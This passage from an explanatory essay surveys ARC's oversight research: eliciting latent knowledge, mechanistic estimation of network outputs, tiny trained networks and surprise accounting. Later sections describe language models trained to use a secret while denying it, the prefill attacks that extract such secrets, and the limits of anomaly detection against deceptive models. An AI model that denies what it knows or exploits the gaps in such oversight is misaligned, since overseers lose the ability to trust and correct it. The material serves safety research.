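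ARC offered prizes for solutions, and *ELK prize results* describes one strategy that earned honorable mentions, rewarding reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening in the world. If two situations produce identical videos, the human simulator has to give the same answer in both, while a direct translator can tell them apart. But a reporter could also tell them apart without being truthful. If a thief's body heat warms the vault slightly, a reporter could vary its answer to some unrelated question with the temperature and still say the diamond is safe.

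The problem is narrower than ascription universality. It concerns a single model, and a solution has to report the truth only when the predictor unambiguously knows it, so nobody has to judge strange ways of ascribing beliefs. For the bank's payment network, a solution would automatically find the sentence "If h1 is 1, the account has probably been stolen."

Even the narrower problem may still require too much computation. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a gap between the understanding that training can build through many small adjustments and the understanding that people can build through scientific inquiry with similar computing resources. If the gap is large, a tree that investigates a network by ordinary scientific inquiry will need much more than k times the network's computation.

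### Running the network as a baseline

ARC's more recent work starts with the problem of estimating a network's average output over random inputs. People normally do this by sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. A blind tree can sample as well as anyone. ARC wants to know whether analyzing the weights can give a more accurate estimate for the same amount of computation.

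It can for a single ReLU unit. Let z be a standard normal variable, the bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of ReLU(z) is

𝔼[ReLU(z)] = ∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

ReLU(z) has a standard deviation of about 0.584, so the average of N samples has a standard error of 0.584/√N. With 10,000 samples, that is about 0.006. Getting it down to 0.00001 would take 3.4 billion samples, while the formula takes a few operations.

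Analysis has the greatest advantage over sampling when events are rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of an alarm that goes off only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the alarm goes off with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling the alarm directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million runs.

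This works only if the conditions are independent. If a single fault caused all three, the alarm would go off one time in a million, a trillion times as often as if they were independent. Someone who has only run the system a few million times can't tell which is true, so the evidence for independence has to come from studying how the system works.

### The matching sampling principle

*Competing with sampling* turns this into a general conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Take any type of network M, with weights θ. Its input has two parts, a context c and a random part x. The conjecture is that there is an estimator G that can predict the average output in each context, given a short explanation π of how the network works:

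𝔼_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − 𝔼_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · 𝔼_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

The left side is G's squared error, averaged over contexts. The right side is the error from running the network on 1/ε² random inputs. G has to do at least this well in about the same time. The explanation also can't be much longer than the weights, and G has to be "mechanistic".

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator works from the network's structure and never extrapolates from inputs it has tried to inputs it hasn't. Suppose a rough argument gives 0 as a program's average output, but the program returns 1 on each of the first hundred inputs tried. Treating those inputs as a sample would give an estimate near 1. A mechanistic estimator may count only the hundred inputs it has tried. If inputs are 20 bits long, there are 1,048,576 of them, so its estimate must be 100/1,048,576, or about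 0.0001. The estimate can be higher only if π contains a reason for it to be.

The standard for a mechanistic estimator is stricter than Christiano's in one way. A universal overseer may rely on an intuition "because it works", but a mechanistic estimator must not rely on the network's track record at all. This rule guards against models that behave well only when people are checking.

The context is there to stop π from simply stating the average for G to copy. Someone looking for a network's beliefs can cheat in the same way, by writing a factor of RSA-2048 into the rule for reading those beliefs.

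The payment network shows how contexts help. It approves three of its eight possible inputs, so the explanation "3/8" would give the right average. But if the context is x3, which is 1 when a field on the form is empty, "3/8" is wrong for both values, because the network approves three quarters of the inputs with x3 = 0 and none with x3 = 1. An explanation that describes what causes a hold gives the right answer for both. With only two possible values, π could still list both answers, but a 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values, and no explanation of the permitted length could list an answer for each.

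Even if a good explanation exists, someone has to find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the conjecture, in which an explaining algorithm follows the training and builds π along the way, taking about as long as the training does. If each takes n steps, the total is 2n. Christiano wanted an overseer that takes kn steps for a computation of n steps, so k would be about 2 here.

ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read these explanations, which would be in a formal language and might be as large and incomprehensible as the network. So even a proof of the conjecture wouldn't produce an overseer that meets Christiano's standard, which requires it to answer questions in a language people use. ARC plans to use the estimator directly. It would build a program that classifies outputs as catastrophic or not, estimate how often the network would produce a catastrophic one, and train the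 network to lower that estimate. If the network has information about a kind of harm that the classifier can't detect, even a perfect estimate of how often the classifier labels an output catastrophic won't reveal it. ARC treats that as a separate problem.

### Networks with random weights

ARC's strongest result so far is about untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights. These are plain stacks of layers, like the payment network. They estimated the network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

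The method summarizes the numbers in each layer by their cumulants and computes each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input. The first cumulants are the averages of the units' values, and the second are their variances and covariances. The third and higher ones measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The effect of multiplying by the weights is easy to compute exactly. The method approximates the effect of the activation function, such as ReLU, with the first terms of a series.

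A small example shows why the higher cumulants matter. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal variables, and suppose the network computes

y = ReLU(ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂))

Each inner ReLU has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so the difference between them has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If that difference were normally distributed, the average of y would be 0.399 × √0.682 ≈ 0.329. The true average is 0.282, so treating the difference as normal gives an answer 17% too high. With 256 such terms, half added and half subtracted, the error falls to about 0.04%, because a sum of many independent terms is close to normal. This is why the method works best for wide networks, and why tracking more cumulants makes it more accurate when the network is wide enough.

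Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error ε, their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε², where n is the layer width, while sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². For wide enough networks, their algorithm is therefore faster by a factor that grows with the width. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, so the evidence for ReLU comes from experiments.

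In those experiments, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for networks with two hidden layers and width 256. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, because nobody has seriously tried to make the code fast.

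Wu and colleagues also tested their algorithm on rare events by estimating how often a value in the last layer exceeds 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same budget would have about a 1% chance of producing an event this rare even once, and would otherwise give an estimate of zero.

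The estimates can also guide training. In one test, the researchers trained a small network to imitate a larger random one by reducing an estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

ARC has found competitive estimators for a few other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas (*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*). *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites outsiders to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

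These results show that analyzing a network's weights can work better than running the network, which was far from obvious. But a random network is very easy to dominate, because an observer has no reason to trust a belief ascribed to random weights. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be to update the explanation each time training adjusts the weights.

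### Networks that have learned something

The method for random networks relies on the lower cumulants containing most of the information, and training can break this assumption. Suppose a and b are independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and a trained unit c is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Each of the three is 1 half the time, and any two of them are independent. A summary that stops at covariances can't distinguish them from three independent coins, so it would give a 1/8 chance that all three are 1. The true chance is zero, because c is 0 whenever a and b are both 1. ARC suspects that the estimator could be given some kind of advice about which higher cumulants to track, but hasn't worked out how to produce it.

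*Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, describes experiments on small trained transformers with one to four layers. Methods that used the network's internals beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. But the best results came from importance sampling, which still runs the network, but on inputs chosen to make the rare output more likely, and then corrects for that choice.

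ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, shows how quickly the difficulty grows. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. ARC's researchers have every weight and know exactly what these networks were trained to do.

The smallest network they describe has 10 weights and reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a handmade version that is easy to follow. After reading both numbers it holds two hidden values:

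A = ReLU(x₁ − x₀)

B = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

Its score for the first position is A − B, and its score for the second is B − A. If the numbers are 3 and 5, then A is 2 and B is 0, so the scores are 2 and −2 and the network correctly picks the first number. The trained network's weights have the same signs but slightly different sizes, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC derived that error rate from the weights in a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

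Someone emulating this network would write down A and B without knowing what they represented. The analysis lets a person say that A is how much the second number exceeds the first. A bridging hypothesis is supposed to provide this kind of interpretation, and here the interpretation could be proved correct.

ARC also has a method, called surprise accounting, for telling an explanation like this from a brute-force check of every case. Each check adds one bit to the total if it had an even chance of coming out the way it did, and more if the result was less likely. For the 10-weight network, the total is 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing slopes, and 22 for finding that two pairs of numbers were almost exactly equal. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that went into training it, and thinks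 40 is plausibly low enough here. In a deep network, checking every case separately would add far more bits than the weights contain, so it wouldn't count as full understanding.

The next network has 32 weights and takes three numbers as input. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling on this network and believes it more or less understands it, though ARC is less sure of this.

The third has 432 weights and 16 hidden units, takes a list of ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out roughly what five of the units do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Others compute the largest number with one position left out, which helps because when the largest number is left out, the result is the second largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 hidden units.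 Most of the trained network's other 11 units have dense connections, and nobody at ARC has matched them to parts of the handmade design. ARC would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to estimate the accuracy of this network, or most of the larger ones in the collection, as efficiently as sampling does.

Emulating this network is easy by comparison. One run takes about 5,200 multiplications and additions, so at ten seconds each, one person could do it in about 15 hours. A group of specialists who had the same weights and knew the task tried hard to explain the network and didn't succeed. ARC's standard is high, since it wants an estimate of the network's accuracy and not just a description of its parts. An overseer might meet Christiano's standard for this network with less, for instance by finding the second-largest of the ten numbers itself, but only because people already know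 how to find the right answer.

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes the same gap for a large language model. People can test GPT-5.6 on randomly generated math problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict that number from its weights. Christiano writes that the model is a "giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic" to its users.

He divides ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that everything a computation reliably does has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising result they have found. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives this less than a 50% chance. The second bet closely resembles his hope in 2019 that finding a bridging hypothesis wouldn't be much harder than finding the program it interprets.

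Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. AIcrowd, which runs the prize contest with ARC, also calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

### Why the weights may not be enough

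Cryptographic theory gives a reason to doubt that an overseer could always work from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble any program so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. A tree could run a scrambled network perfectly but have no feasible way to interpret it.

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, gives this as the reason ARC wants to watch networks during training. If an observer records each piece of structure as training adds it, later scrambling matters less. Christiano's definition allows an overseer to use the training history, because it counts training as part of the computation and lets a practical overseer use the computation as a hint. A bank that bought a finished payment network couldn't watch its training.

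The same account discusses mechanistic anomaly detection, which comes closer to ascription universality. It aims to notice when a model's output looks good for the wrong reason, such as when a vault camera shows a diamond because someone hacked the camera. A working detector would catch deceptive models. But the researcher writes that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. Some of his colleagues are more optimistic, though they have mostly set the idea aside while they try to explain why models perform well at all.

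### Extracting planted secrets

Another way to test an overseer is to train a model to know something and deny it, then see whether an investigator can find out what the model knows. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) does this with three families of language models. Each family uses specific knowledge in its answers but denies having it when asked directly. For example, one model writes replies that fit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender.

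These models are like the bank's chatbot that denied thefts. A blind tree would repeat the denial, although an observer could infer from the model's other replies that it believes the user is female.

The investigator in these experiments was another language model, which had to guess the secret. Cywiński and colleagues gave it the results of various techniques and measured how much each one helped. These included black-box techniques, which only use the inputs and outputs of the model keeping the secret, and white-box techniques, which also use its internal values.

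The most effective techniques in all three settings were based on prefill attacks, which are black-box. The investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. If the answer begins with "The user's gender is", for example, the model may complete the sentence truthfully, even though it would have refused or lied if it had written the whole answer itself.

This complicates the case against blind emulation, because a prefill attack doesn't require anyone to interpret the weights. A tree with the weights could run the model on any text, so it could use this attack too. It would need to choose the right text and have some reason to believe the completion over the denial, but it wouldn't need a bridging hypothesis for any hidden unit. Running a language model on well-chosen inputs may therefore reveal some of the knowledge that its ordinary answers leave out. The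 payment network has only eight possible inputs and one output, so a tree couldn't try anything similar on it.

If an investigator believes the denial, they fail Christiano's test in the same way as the blind payment tree. A guess about gender is right about half the time, so a technique has to be clearly more accurate than that to show it has extracted anything.

A success in such a test covers one secret of one kind. Cywiński and colleagues planted each secret, so they knew there was something to find and could recognize the right answer. Each secret was also easy to put into words. Nobody planted the curve in Christiano's image classifier, and the investigator wouldn't know to ask about it. Some of what a network learns may not correspond to any English phrase that could begin an answer.

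Experiments can refute the claim that an overseer dominates a model, but no number of successful extractions can prove it. A single extracted fact refutes the claim if the judge trusts the fact and the overseer's own answer conflicts with it. But an overseer that found all of 100 secrets that researchers had planted at random in the same way could still be missing up to about 3% of secrets of that kind, since an overseer that missed 3% would find all 100 about one time in twenty. For knowledge that a model picked up in ordinary training, researchers don't even have a list of secrets to sample from.
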